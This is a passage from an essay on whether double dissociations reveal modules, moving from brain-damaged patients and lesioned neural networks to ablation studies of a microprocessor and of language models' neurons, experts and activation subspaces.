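A single dissociation can still be strong evidence against a particular theory. In the 1960s, the leading theory held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice studied a patient, K.F., who could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. When Warrington first described the case, Shallice told her it was theoretically impossible. Chater argues more generally that even one dissociation can strongly constrain theories if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it.

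### Plaut's network

David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) analyses a neural network that shows a double dissociation although, in his view, it has no separable components. Plaut and Shallice had built the network in 1993 to study deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make mistakes such as reading "forest" as "tree". Most people with this disorder read concrete words better than abstract ones, but one known patient, C.A.V., read abstract words better. He could read "applause" and "evidence" but not "milk" or "tree".

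The network learned to pronounce 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". It maps a word's letters to its meaning, then maps the meaning to sounds. Each meaning is a pattern over 98 features, such as "found in woods" or "has duration". Concrete words have 18.2 features on average and abstract words have 4.7, because people can usually say more about a rope than about a role.

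The network computes a word's meaning in two stages. Connections from the letters, through a small layer of intermediate units, produce a rough version. A loop through "clean-up" units then refines it, for instance by filling in features that usually go with those already present.

Plaut and Shallice cut random connections at one stage or the other, 50 times for each location and amount of damage. The table compares the average results with the scores of two patients.

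| | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Patient P.W. | 67% | 13% |
| Network without 20% of the connections from the letters | 53% | 25% |
| Patient C.A.V. | 36% | 55% |
| Network without 70% of the connections to the clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

The two damaged networks form a cross-over, so they pass Shallice's test. The opposite impairments also appear when the same proportion of connections, 70%, is cut in either place. After damage near the letters, the network read concrete words better (7% against 2%), and after damage to the clean-up loop, it read abstract words better (43% against 28%).

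Both sets of connections help to process every word, though a researcher who saw only these scores might report one module for concrete words and another for abstract words. Concrete words have many features that tend to occur together, so the clean-up loop can repair a poor first version of their meaning. The network therefore still reads them fairly well after damage near the letters, but reads them less well when the loop fails. Abstract words have few features for the loop to use, so reading them depends more on an accurate first version.

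Whether this is a double dissociation "without modularity" depends partly on the definition. The computer scientist John Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), thinks the only real disagreement is about whether to call the two damaged places modules. The two places do different jobs, and one can damage either without damaging the other, so they would probably qualify as what Carruthers calls dissociable functional components. One can correctly infer from the scores that the network has parts that differ in some way, but the scores are misleading about what those parts do.

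Plaut raised the further problem that two lesions of the same size in the same place can affect individual patients differently, because they cut different connections. Malharin and colleagues examined this in a simpler network, which connects letters directly to meanings and the meaning units to one another. They trained ten versions and damaged ten copies of each, giving 100 simulated patients for each place and amount of damage. Cutting connections from the letters usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some networks did worse on concrete words. Two patients with equal damage to the same part could therefore together show a double dissociation.

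Malharin and colleagues counted even small differences, so some of these exceptions may be noise. The same can happen with real patients, because researchers tend to publish the most striking cases and may find opposite impairments by chance if they choose from enough patients.

Bullinaria and Nick Chater damaged networks that had no modules and whose units all shared in the same task. Small networks often produced convincing double dissociations, because a few units had such large effects that each was almost a module by itself. Larger networks produced only single dissociations, with words that follow the usual rules surviving better than exceptions. The networks sometimes needed tens or hundreds of times as many units as the task required before the false double dissociations disappeared. A double dissociation is therefore better evidence of modules in a large system than in a small one.

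### Evidence rather than proof

Davies replies to such simulations that neuropsychologists never needed double dissociation as proof. Teuber did write that it was needed for "conclusive proof", but by 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz had pointed out that the conclusion does not follow logically. On Davies's account, neuropsychologists infer separate components because these best explain the evidence, as scientists do in other fields. A simulation like Plaut's adds a rival explanation, and researchers then have to find out which one better fits the evidence from people.

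Some double dissociations clearly have an explanation other than modules. Shallice imagines two patients with blind spots in different places. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, and the other has the reverse pattern. This is a double dissociation, but nobody would say that vision has a 9-degree module and a 15-degree module. The visual field is a continuous map, and the patients have damage to different parts of it.

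Reading aloud is a less obvious case. Bullinaria describes a patient, K.T., who could read all regular words and invented words such as "slint" but only 47% of irregular words such as "pint". Another patient, W.B., could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. The dual-route theory explains both cases with one route that looks up whole words and another that applies spelling rules. On this theory, damage to the first route left K.T. relying on the rules, and damage to the second left W.B. able to read only familiar words.

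In 1996, Plaut and colleagues built a single network that learned 2,998 words and read invented words about as well as healthy adults. This refuted the claim by supporters of the dual-route theory that no single mechanism could read both irregular and invented words. But to explain the patients, Plaut and colleagues added a second route that goes through the meanings of words. In the dual-route theory, but not in theirs, each route handles a kind of word that the other cannot. The patients' dissociations were still important evidence, because they helped lead both sides to propose two routes.

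Davies is right about the logic, but a method that gives evidence for modules should also be able to give evidence against them. The dual-route theory allows for patients who lose one route completely and keep the other intact, and no such cases have turned up. The psychologist Max Coltheart, who developed the theory, answers that this is no objection, because the theory makes no claim about how the routes are arranged in the brain, and that arrangement determines whether an injury can destroy one and spare the other. Neuropsychologists similarly discount cases in which two abilities fail together, because separate modules may be close together in the brain. Each point is reasonable, but together they mean that in practice separate losses count in favour of separate modules while joint losses hardly count against them.

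### Damaging a microprocessor

These inferences are hard to check on brains because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It ran the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's early games console. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that reproduces each of the chip's 3,510 main transistors (tiny electrical switches).

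Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall in turn. They counted a game as lost if the system failed to draw its first frame.

| Effect of the damage | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games lost | 1,560 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| One game lost | 186 |
| No game lost | about 1,565 |

About 5% of the transistors therefore looked specific to one game. If disabling one of them stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two form a perfect double dissociation, and a careless researcher might conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor.

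The microprocessor has no part dedicated to Donkey Kong. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor carries a 1 from one column of a sum to the next, and only Donkey Kong, of the games tested, needs that carry to start up. Damaging that transistor would then stop only Donkey Kong in the test, but any other program that needed the same carry would fail too. Jonas and Kording expect that their results would not generalise to other games. Forcing a transistor to stay on might also disturb its neighbours, so a failure does not quite prove that the game needed that transistor.

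The experiment also failed to reveal the modules that the chip does have. Engineers can point to the area that decodes instructions, the registers that hold numbers, and the unit that does arithmetic, and they know how each one's outputs depend on its inputs. Most programs use all of these. Serious damage to either the registers or the decoder would probably stop all three games, so the results would not distinguish between them.

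This test is somewhat unfair to neuropsychology, because brain injuries usually affect large numbers of cells, and a mammal rarely depends on a single neuron as these games depended on single transistors. Larger lesions might have revealed more about function. Jonas and Kording accept that destroying the whole graphics chip, which is separate from the processor, might roughly separate the console's functions. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She finds that all those with a specific display problem have a damaged video card, and correctly concludes that the display needs the video card.

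Both papers object that she still wouldn't know how the computer works. That is true, but a claim about modules can be informative without explaining everything. The more serious problem is that her hammer happened to be the right size to damage just the video card. Someone who can damage only single transistors, or only whole computers, will not find the video card. We may need to know roughly how big the modules are before we can find them this way.

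Jonas and Kording think the choice of tasks mattered too, because a game involves many operations at once. If they had made the processor repeat one arithmetic operation, damage might have shown which transistors that operation needs. Neuroscientists have the same problem, because even a simple task for an animal involves perception, attention and movement.

### When one region has several jobs

Every game uses the processor's arithmetic unit, and parts of the brain may also serve many purposes. In 2010, the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued that the brain regularly reuses the same regions for different purposes, citing brain-imaging studies in which single regions were active in many kinds of task. His argument challenges Fodor's idea that modules have their own circuitry in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists areas for colour, motion, faces and places as proposed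 examples of such circuitry.

A region can be active during a task that doesn't need it, so activity alone is not conclusive evidence of reuse. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they knew that none of these transistors was directly involved in setting it. Damage is a better test of whether a task needs a region. If Anderson is right, damage to one region should often impair several seemingly unrelated abilities.

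Defenders of modules can answer, as Carruthers does, that a module need not have its own brain region. Davies stresses that cognitive neuropsychologists make claims about the components of the mind, not about places in the brain. Teuber's definition required the two patients to have damage in different places, but the later definition does not. The reply makes sense, because a chess program and a spreadsheet can be entirely separate software, each unable to read the other's data, and still run on the same transistors.

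But a hammer could not disable one of those two programs and spare the other. If mental modules share their hardware to the same extent, brain damage will not reveal them, and a defender of modularity will need other evidence that they exist. If they share only some of it, damage can still be informative, provided the defender says in advance which abilities should fail together.

### What a damage study needs

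Suppose a researcher suspects that part of a system is a module for recognising faces. A single task can mislead, because people may fail to name a celebrity in a photograph if they have forgotten the name. The researcher should use several face tasks, such as matching photographs of strangers taken from different angles, and several object tasks whose demands are otherwise the same. If damage to the part impairs all the face tasks and none of the object tasks, forgetting names is no longer a good explanation.

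The face tasks and object tasks also need to be about equally hard for an undamaged system. The study of R.M., who struggled with social contracts but not with precautions, met this condition, so his single dissociation is more informative than most. Other properties, such as word frequency, need to be matched too. Bullinaria found that in a network without modules, common exceptions and rare regular words can show a double dissociation after general damage, because frequency and regularity protect words to different degrees as the damage increases. Someone who had not matched the words for frequency might mistake this for evidence of separate systems for rules and exceptions.

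The researcher should then damage other parts of the same size, preferably many chosen at random. If most of these lesions also impair face recognition more than object recognition, the suspected module is not special. The researcher should report the whole range of results, not just the clearest cases, because Malharin and colleagues found exceptions in both directions after damage to a single set of connections. Researchers cannot choose lesions this way in human patients, whose injuries happen by chance, but they can easily do so in artificial networks, including the language models in which they now look for separate abilities.

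Finally, the claim should predict what will happen on untried tasks. If a transistor is only for Donkey Kong, every other program should run without it. If it carries a 1 in additions, any program that needs that carry should fail, and an engineer could write such a program to check. Plaut's network allows a similar test. If the connections from the letters were a module for abstract words, cutting them should spare any new concrete word. If the number of features matters instead, the same damage should impair a concrete word with very few features as much as an abstract word.

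## Do language models use separate neurons for separate abilities?

A language model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors of a microprocessor one at a time, but the models in this section have up to 2.5 million neurons, too many to test that way on dozens of tasks. Researchers therefore first estimate which neurons matter for a task, then damage only those.

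### Attribution patching

Attribution patching is a fast way to make this estimate. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect and have different correct answers:

- Original: "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are".
- Alternative: "The key on the table", which should continue with "is".

The researcher then takes these steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record every neuron's activation just before the answer.
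2. Measure the lead of "are" over "is", which is the difference between the scores that the model gives the two words.
3. Calculate how fast this lead would grow if a neuron's activation rose slightly. This rate is the neuron's gradient, and one calculation gives it for all neurons at once.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's two activations:

score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

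Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and each extra unit of activation adds 0.2 to the lead of "are". Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores zero if its activation differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect the verb, or if its activation strongly promotes "are" but is the same on both prompts.

The more direct method is to run the model on the alternative prompt, change one neuron's activation from 1 to 3, and measure how much the lead of "are" grows. This takes a separate run for each neuron. Attribution patching needs only a few runs, but it assumes that the lead grows at a constant rate as the activation changes, which may not be true. Researchers should therefore check its estimates by changing the activations directly.

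### Forty-six tasks in six models

Neuroscientists have found that the human brain uses largely different networks for language, for formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic, for reasoning about physical objects, and for reasoning about other people's minds. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the same division in six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They assigned 46 tasks to the four domains. One physical task is to decide whether a rubber duck floats or sinks, and one social task is to decide how Ali feels after winning a competition.

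For each task, they added up each neuron's scores over hundreds or thousands of prompt pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

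They then ran each task while interfering with the top neurons of another. For subject-verb agreement, for example, they gave the model the "keys" prompt but set the other task's top neurons to the values they would have had after "key". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were not.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
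|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

These experiments test whether neurons are functionally specialised by domain, and whether damage to one domain can spare the others. Either claim could have turned out false. If the four domains did not match any division in the models, the figures within and across domains would have been about equal. Han and colleagues reassigned the tasks to domains at random 10,000 times, and the random domains hardly ever produced a gap as large as the real one. The experiments do not test encapsulation, because they do not show what information each domain's neurons can use.

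The averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and about two thirds of all same-domain pairs. Several of these tasks are very similar, such as sums written in digits and sums written in words. If each domain counted equally, the average accuracy loss within a domain would be about 19 points instead of 25.9, still far more than the loss in other domains. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between these two losses was not statistically significant.

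The size of the loss also depends on what replaces the neurons' activity. Values from the alternative prompt remove information and also push the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the six models, Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero or to their average values. The loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 6.2 with zeros and 8.0 with averages, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 3.7 and 1.8. In every case, the loss was still larger within a domain than outside it. A brain injury is more like removing activity than feeding in false information, so these smaller losses are better for comparisons with patients.

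### How much overlap would chance produce?

An overlap of 3.0% sounds close to none, but chance would produce much less. Take a model with 2 million neurons, and choose 2,000 of them at random for one task and another 2,000 for a second. Each neuron in the first set has a one in a thousand chance of being in the second, so we expect the sets to share about two neurons. In general, if each set contains a fraction p of the neurons, the expected Jaccard index is roughly

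p / (2 − p)

For p = 0.001, this is 0.05%. Han and colleagues rescaled their overlaps for one diagram, but 12.9% and 3.0% are raw Jaccard values, so we can compare them directly with the 0.05%. Tasks in different domains overlap about 60 times as much as random sets would.

The random sets are a slightly unfair comparison because Han and colleagues considered only neurons with positive scores, and most of the top neurons were in the middle and later layers. If only a tenth of the neurons had a real chance of selection, the expected overlap would be about 0.5%, which is still well below 3.0%. Some neurons therefore matter for tasks in more than one domain. They might help the model follow instructions or choose between two options, since many of the tasks require both.

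Tasks in the same domain use mostly different top neurons. Two sets of 2,000 neurons with a Jaccard index of 12.9% share about 457 neurons, or 23% of each set. Two sets with an index of 3.0% share about 117, or 6%. So a task shares less than a quarter of its top neurons with a typical task in the same domain. If using mostly different neurons were enough to make two modules, two physical reasoning tasks would usually count as two modules.

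The gap between domains also depends on how many neurons one counts. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cutoffs, and the formula above gives the chance level for each.

| Neurons counted for each task | Expected by chance | Different domains | Same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 0.03% | 2.4% | 12.8% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| Top 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| Top 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% |

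When the top 5% of neurons are counted for each task, tasks in the same domain overlap only 1.4 times as much as tasks in different domains. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only part of the 10.2% overlap. Han and colleagues reasonably conclude that specialisation is concentrated in the neurons with the highest scores. Specialisation in these models is therefore a matter of degree, and "largely distinct sets of neurons" describes only the highest-scoring neurons.

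### GPT-2 and the wording of the tasks

Attribution patching might sort these tasks into four domains in any model, just because of how the researchers wrote the tasks. To check, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2-small, an early model with 124 million weights. They counted a prompt pair as correct only if the model preferred the right answer to both versions, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-2-small scored 77% on language but only 3% to 9% on the three kinds of reasoning, because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions.

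In GPT-2, tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks in different domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. So the method does not yield four clear domains in every trained model, and the way the tasks were written cannot produce them by itself.

GPT-2 hardly responded to the difference between the two versions of a reasoning problem, so attribution patching had little to measure. We would expect a weak result from such a model whether or not better models are modular, so GPT-2 is not an example of a model that can reason without modules. It also differs from the other models in size and training, which might matter too. A model that solved all the reasoning tasks with the same neurons would be a more informative comparison, though perhaps nobody knows how to build one.

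Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures that ranged from counting shared words to comparing the meanings of whole sentences. They scored each grouping by how well it matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best of the four prompt measures scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted, but the excess was much smaller after controlling for sentence meaning than after controlling for any of the other three measures.

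This makes it unlikely that similar prompts explain the whole result, but the measures did not include the answers. Attribution patching scores neurons by their effect on the choice between two answers. The answers are all numbers in the arithmetic tasks and all feelings in the three emotion tasks. A neuron that favours "joy" over "sadness" could rank highly in all three emotion tasks even if it played no part in working out how anyone feels. One could test this by giving social and physical questions the same two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", and checking whether the model still used different neurons for each kind of question.

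An older experiment gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules among a network's weights instead of its neurons. They tested whether networks use different weights for different operations, and whether they reuse the same weights when an operation recurs. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that either kept each weight or set it to zero. They rewarded the mask for good performance on one part of the task and penalised it for keeping weights, so the weights that survived were roughly those needed for that part.

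To test whether networks use different weights for different operations, researchers had a network either add or multiply two numbers, and found some tendency to do so. To test whether networks reuse weights for the same operation, they gave a network four numbers and had it compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. An efficient network could have used the same weights for both sums. But when the researchers removed the weights needed for the first sum from a recurrent network (one that processes its input over several steps), accuracy on that sum fell to 2% while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. Removing the weights for the second sum had the reverse effect.

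This is almost a perfect double dissociation, but both halves of the network were performing the same operation. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether two tasks shared weights depended more on whether they shared inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same operation. Their networks were far smaller than modern language models, which may reuse operations more. Still, if language models work similarly, tasks might share neurons only because their answers are similar.

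### Are the chosen neurons worse to lose than random ones?

Han and colleagues did not report the effect of ablating random neurons. Their comparison between domains largely serves the same purpose, because the neurons from another domain are equally numerous and also important for something. Other researchers have compared their chosen neurons with random ones, and the results differ between abilities.

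The evidence is fairly good for grammar. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied 67 grammatical rules in seven models. For each rule, they found the 1% of units (individual numbers in each layer's output) whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They did this separately for two halves of the sentences, and 63% to 95% of the units were the same both times. When they instead randomly labelled half of a set of grammatical sentences "ungrammatical", the overlap was 1%, as expected by chance.

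Setting the chosen units to zero reduced accuracy on new sentences by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The loss was 21 points in Gemma but less than 1 in DeepSeek, so these results do not support the claim that all these models have dissociable units for grammar.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested whether linguists' categories correspond to groups of units, and found that some do not. Agreement rules, such as the one that requires "the keys are", shared many units with one another, but quantifier rules shared few, even though each rule had its own consistent set. This test defines a module by functional specialisation, and the quantifier result is an example of a negative finding.

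*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a larger effect. Disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41% of the time. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer changed it less than 4% of the time. This is good evidence that the neurons matter for predicting the next word. To show that they are specialised for grammar, researchers would also need to find abilities that remain when these neurons are disabled.

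The same kind of test has failed for reasoning. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, borrowed a method from brain imaging. They looked for units for understanding other minds by comparing activity during ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten about an out-of-date photograph. They looked for units for mathematics by comparing activity during hard and easy sums. They then ablated the most active 1% of units, the least active 1%, or a random 1%, in 16 models.

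Losing the most active units did not harm performance significantly more than losing the others on any of six tests. On one mathematics test, losing the least active units did more harm. Losing the "mathematics" units also harmed performance on stories about beliefs more than losing the "other minds" units did. If the models had dissociable modules for these abilities and the method could find them, these results should have been the opposite.

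This does not refute Han and colleagues, because Jamaa and colleagues chose units by how active they were, while attribution patching also takes into account their effect on the answer. Twenty short stories may also be too few to identify the right units. But the disagreement means that the phrase "the neurons for social reasoning" has no clear meaning unless we specify the method used to find them.

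*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises a further problem with setting neurons to zero, in response to earlier work on a "language network" in these models. Some neurons are rarely near zero, so setting them to zero may disrupt the whole model, whatever they normally do. If the chosen neurons are unusually active, random neurons are a poor control for this. That is one reason to test whether the damage spares other abilities, as Han and colleagues did.

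The choice of method can reverse a result. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, searched 17 models for neurons that specialise in one human language. They found such neurons, but when damage affected two languages unequally, which one it affected more depended on how they had ranked the neurons. The neurons most selective for a concept also looked much less selective on new data. In one model, a score for how well these neurons distinguished the concept fell from about 6 to about 2, and for several concepts it was then lower than for made-up concepts.

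### Searches that must return modules

The studies above all began with abilities that the researchers had chosen. Researchers can instead have a program group the neurons first, then study what each group does. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort neurons and texts into shared groups, so that each group's neurons are highly active on its texts. Here a module is a set of neurons that are active on the same kind of text.

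Yu and colleagues' program must place every neuron in exactly one of K groups, and the researcher chooses K, so the program cannot show that a model has no modules or that a neuron belongs to two. When K is 10, it finds a group for programming, and when K is 20, it splits that group into more specialised ones. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions, but a program that has to find more groups will always divide something. They also show that each group is more active on its own texts than on others, but the program is designed to produce this difference and would probably do so to some extent even if someone shuffled the activations.

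In one test that could have failed, they used the average activity of each group to predict a text's topic. With 20 groups in their largest model, they were right 82% of the time, but a standard clustering program that produced different groups was right 79% of the time. The groups carry information about topics, but so do other groupings of the neurons. The main experiments compare their program only with other clustering methods, and a comparison with random groups of the same sizes would have been useful.

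*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also groups a model's internal features into "parcels", named after the regions on brain maps. The parcels' activity helped predict people's brain activity as they listened to or read language. This is a reason to find the parcels useful, but a grouping can be useful for prediction even if its parts constantly interact and damaging one would harm the rest.

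Bhandari and colleagues found no clear advantage in training their communities of components over random groups of equal size. They also checked whether skills in the same community belonged to the same cognitive function, such as memory or social cognition, and found that they did not. This seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' four domains, but both results could be correct because Bhandari and colleagues studied older Llama models and grouped components much larger than single neurons.

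### Expert modules in Command A+

Some language models have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Cohere's Command A+ has 128 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that processes every token. Its designers separated the experts but, as with neurons, did not assign them subjects.

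Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether groups of experts specialise in a language or an ability, using rules that they fixed before they damaged anything. They identified six families of 16 experts each, by finding the experts that the router particularly favoured for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, computer code or general reasoning. They then stopped the router from choosing a family's experts, so that it had to use others. A family counted as a module if it met two conditions:

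- Removing it did clearly more harm to its own kind of text than removing 16 random experts did. The threshold was two standard deviations above the average harm from about ten random sets.
- The worst harm to any other kind of text was at most one third of the harm to its own. They compared languages with languages and abilities with abilities.

They measured harm by how much less probability the model gave to the correct text. A rise of 1.8 on their scale means the probability of a typical token fell to about a sixth of its original value.

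| Family | Harm to its own text | Threshold from random experts | One third of own harm | Worst harm to other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 (general) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.03 | not given |

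Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass on these figures, though Spanish passes by only 0.002. Code fails by 0.009. Arabic was the only family that still passed when Salomone and colleagues allowed for statistical uncertainty in the measurements.

Whether the other families looked like modules also depended on the measurement. The Spanish family looked like a clear module on one collection of texts, but on Wikipedia articles, removing it harmed Arabic too. When the model had to solve problems instead, removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, so the family no longer looked selective. That test used only 25 mathematics problems, so the 16 points amount to four problems. Removing the code family made the text of programming problems much harder for the model to predict but had no measurable effect on its ability to solve them.

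The limit of one third is arbitrary, and the number of families that pass depends on it. Four of the six families would pass with a limit of one half, before any allowance for uncertainty, and none would pass with a limit of one fifth. The researchers fixed the limit in advance, however, so they could not choose it to suit the results. Most families failed this test of whether they are dissociable and specialised, which shows that the test can give a negative result.

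Salomone and colleagues also tested whether their method would find modules that exist. They applied it to another mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which earlier researchers had reported separate experts for languages and for tasks, and they found the same separation. But this result concerns which experts the router chooses, so it doesn't show that the ablation test would detect modules. They also had no model known to lack modules.

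A family could also fail because other experts can do the same work. Blocking up to 32 of the experts that the model uses for all kinds of text lowered accuracy on general questions by only about 11 points. If several groups of experts can each process code, removing one may have little effect. The families might also be the wrong groups, since how often the router chose an expert did not predict how selective the damage would be.

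These results conflict less with Han and colleagues' results than they seem to. The code family failed because removing it harmed mathematics, but Han and colleagues put code and mathematics in the same domain and found that they share neurons. Salomone and colleagues asked whether code is separate from mathematics, while Han and colleagues asked whether both are separate from language and from reasoning about people and objects. A model could easily have a module for formal reasoning without a separate one for code.

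## If a module can be any subspace of the activations, can the search for one fail?

The tests in the previous section looked for modules among whole neurons or whole experts. They could miss a real division, because a network can keep two kinds of information apart without giving either its own neurons.

Suppose two neurons carry two numbers, a and b. The first neuron's activation is a + b and the second's is a − b. Each neuron responds to both numbers, so setting either neuron to zero distorts both. But the next layer can recover a by adding the activations and halving the result, and b by subtracting the second activation from the first and halving. If a is 3 and b is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. Changing them to 1 and −1 sets a to 0 and leaves b at 1.

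In the two-dimensional space of these activations, a and b have separate directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Researchers therefore also look for modules among subspaces, which are sets of directions in activation space. But a layer has infinitely many subspaces and only a finite number of groups of neurons, so a search through subspaces might find a "module" in any network.

### Three nested definitions

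Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use three definitions of a module, each easier to satisfy than the one before. They multiply a layer's activation vector h by a matrix Q:

z = Qh

They then divide the coordinates of z into a block for task A, a block for task B and a block for everything else. The definitions differ in what Q may do:

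- Permutation: Q only reorders the neurons, so a module is a group of neurons.
- Rotation: Q can turn the space but must keep all lengths and angles the same. This is enough for the example above.
- Bounded invertible linear map: Q can also stretch and skew the space, as long as its condition number stays below a limit. The condition number is the largest factor by which Q stretches any direction, divided by the smallest. For a rotation it is 1.

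To see what the third definition adds, suppose the two activations are a + b and b. The direction for a is now (1, 0) and the direction for b is (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. No rotation can give each number its own coordinate, because coordinate axes are perpendicular and rotations don't change angles. A linear map can, by subtracting the second activation from the first to get a and keeping the second as b.

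To ablate a module, Saha and colleagues compute z, set one block to zero, convert back to activations with the inverse of Q, and let the network carry on. They score the outcome with a double dissociation index:

index = (smaller of the two intended losses) − (larger of the two unintended losses)

Suppose ablating A's block lowers performance by 60 percentage points on task A and 5 on task B, while ablating B's block lowers it by 50 points on B and 10 on A. The index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Negative values count as zero.

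### Where the searches succeeded and failed

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 neurons on 11 simple tasks from cognitive neuroscience. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the rule "replace a negative number with zero", and others used tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Earlier work had found groups of specialised neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

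One pair of tasks has little in common. The network must point away from a stimulus in one and report which of two stimuli is stronger in the other. On this pair, the softplus networks scored 0.59 with groups of neurons, 0.73 with rotations and 0.70 with linear maps. The tanh networks scored 0.00 with neurons chosen by how much their activity varied in each task, and 0.08 when a program searched for a better grouping. They scored 0.37 with rotations and 0.47 with linear maps.

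The search failed for pairs of tasks that overlap, such as comparing two stimuli at once and comparing them after a delay. Even with the most favourable settings for the linear map, no overlapping pair scored above about 0.05 in either kind of network. So the third definition, though weak, does exclude some cases.

In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received simulated moving coloured dots and a cue for whether to report the motion or the colour. Neurons and rotations gave scores near zero, but linear maps gave about 0.28. In one set of tests, ablating the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, roughly chance, but accuracy on colour fell only to 84%. Ablating the colour subspace reduced accuracy on colour much more than accuracy on motion.

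The evidence for image and language models is weaker. The paper's abstract describes these models as dissociating under ablation, but the experiments test them only by retrieval. For images, Saha and colleagues repainted photographs in the styles of various paintings, then trained Q to bring pictures with the same content together in one subspace and pictures with the same style together in another. For each new picture, they checked which others lay nearest in each subspace. For language, they did the same with sentences that share meaning or grammatical structure.

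| Map | Style matches, right subspace against wrong one | Content matches, right subspace against wrong one | Grammar score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 times | 1.0 times | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 7.2 times | 2.6 times | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Linear map | 16.1 times | 5.3 times | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The first two columns of figures are for the image model Swin Base, and the last two are for the language model Pythia 410M. The language scores are 0 if both subspaces yield matches equally well and 1 if the wrong subspace yields none. Some image models did not divide this way. In the ResNet family, even linear maps gave ratios below 1.3.

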